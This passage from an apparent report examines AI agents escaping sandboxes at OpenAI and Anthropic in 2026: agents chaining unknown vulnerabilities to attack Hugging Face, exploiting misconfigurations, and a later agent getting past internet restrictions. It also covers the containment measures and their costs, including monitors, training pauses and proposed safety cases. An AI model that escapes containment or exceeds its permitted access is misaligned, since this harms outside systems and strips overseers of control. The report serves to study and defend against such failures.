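Rajan's results suggest that an older or weaker model is a poor test of a sandbox meant for a new model. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to have the model they are about to test search the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the exercise, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, because nobody knows yet whether the first can contain the model.

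OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox before July, but its agents combined previously unknown vulnerabilities that the tests had missed. A model searching for holes beforehand could have found the route through OpenAI's package server if it had looked long enough. Anthropic recommends lengthy testing before partners run an evaluation, because they may run it thousands of times.

The results also depend on which systems developers choose to test. Anthropic has used models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and in early April it began a company-wide effort to improve its security. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The break-ins it found in July happened in these evaluations.

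When Anthropic later reviewed transcripts of its own recent evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software to reach forbidden resources outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. These results are encouraging about the sandbox software, but a wrong setting can let a model get around even a strong sandbox.

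### What the precautions cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. As of 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

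Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued during the pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which makes sense because delaying that research could also delay better safeguards.

Monitoring uses computing power for as long as an agent runs. OpenAI runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity for every token it produces, and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators that are more powerful but need more computation. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models, though the figure varies considerably with the type of work.

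Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused development of most new features. Some researchers left their usual training work to help. Training in higher-risk environments stopped for several weeks, and at the end of August some of those environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

Precautions can also make the agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up current documentation or download an unfamiliar tool. OpenAI lets some high-risk work use a service that supplies stored copies of web material, and allows live access for other work only case by case. Testers who want to know what a real attacker could do may need the internet, as AISI did. Anthropic says it will work with these testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.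 If they can't, a less realistic test is safer.

These burdens give a developer a reason to relax its rules once attention moves elsewhere, particularly if its competitors have weaker ones. Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for that to take its own precautions, but they would be easier to keep if its rivals had to bear similar burdens.

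### Did the reforms hold?

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, one of its agents again got past restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model, after internal safety tests.

Keeping agents off the internet was a central purpose of the August reforms, so the escape counts against them, though it doesn't show that every layer failed. Some of OpenAI's research still hadn't received upgrades in late August, and the agent may have escaped from an older environment or found a gap in a new one. The response was much faster than in the summer.

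Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protects customers from a model that OpenAI does not consider ready. It does less to prevent incidents like the one in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and most of them used a model the company never planned to release. A shelved model is still a risk while staff train or test it with tools.

The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* accepts that OpenAI's action plan includes useful practical measures, but argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The measures on isolation and passwords are prosaic, but the plan also changes training, for example by teaching models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI is setting thresholds for how serious misbehaviour must be before staff contain a model at once, correct it during training or make changes before the next run. It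 is uncertain whether these changes address the cause, and an agent's escape a month later is a reason for doubt.

### Making the case before training continues

In September OpenAI also proposed requiring a *safety case* before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. Like the 30-minute rule for alerts, the proposal would require the people who want to proceed to show why they should, but it would apply to whole training runs.

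For a run like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, the main claim might be that no agent can damage systems outside the test. The developer would have to support it with narrower claims:

- The agents have no route to the internet, including through services they share.
- If one gets out anyway, a monitor will notice before it can do serious harm.
- Somebody with the authority to stop the run will respond in time.
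- The tasks can be solved, and an agent that gets stuck has a way to stop.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A hack agent's failed attempts to escape could support the first, and a rehearsed alert could support the third. The developer would also have to state which events would invalidate the argument, such as a new vulnerability or a more capable model, and stop the run if any of these occurred.

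OpenAI could have written a plausible but wrong argument for the first claim in early July, after rebuilding the package server. The other three claims would have been much harder to defend, because the chain-of-thought monitor was not running on the test, staff had already let an alert pass, and no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

A safety case is most useful if its reviewers assume that agents will get past the sandbox and ask what happens next. It loses much of its value if the team that wants to start the run also writes the argument, chooses the evidence and approves the result. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments, and the AI judge in Rajan's audit approved repairs that did not work. Someone outside the team should at least be able to choose the hack agent and repeat its attacks.
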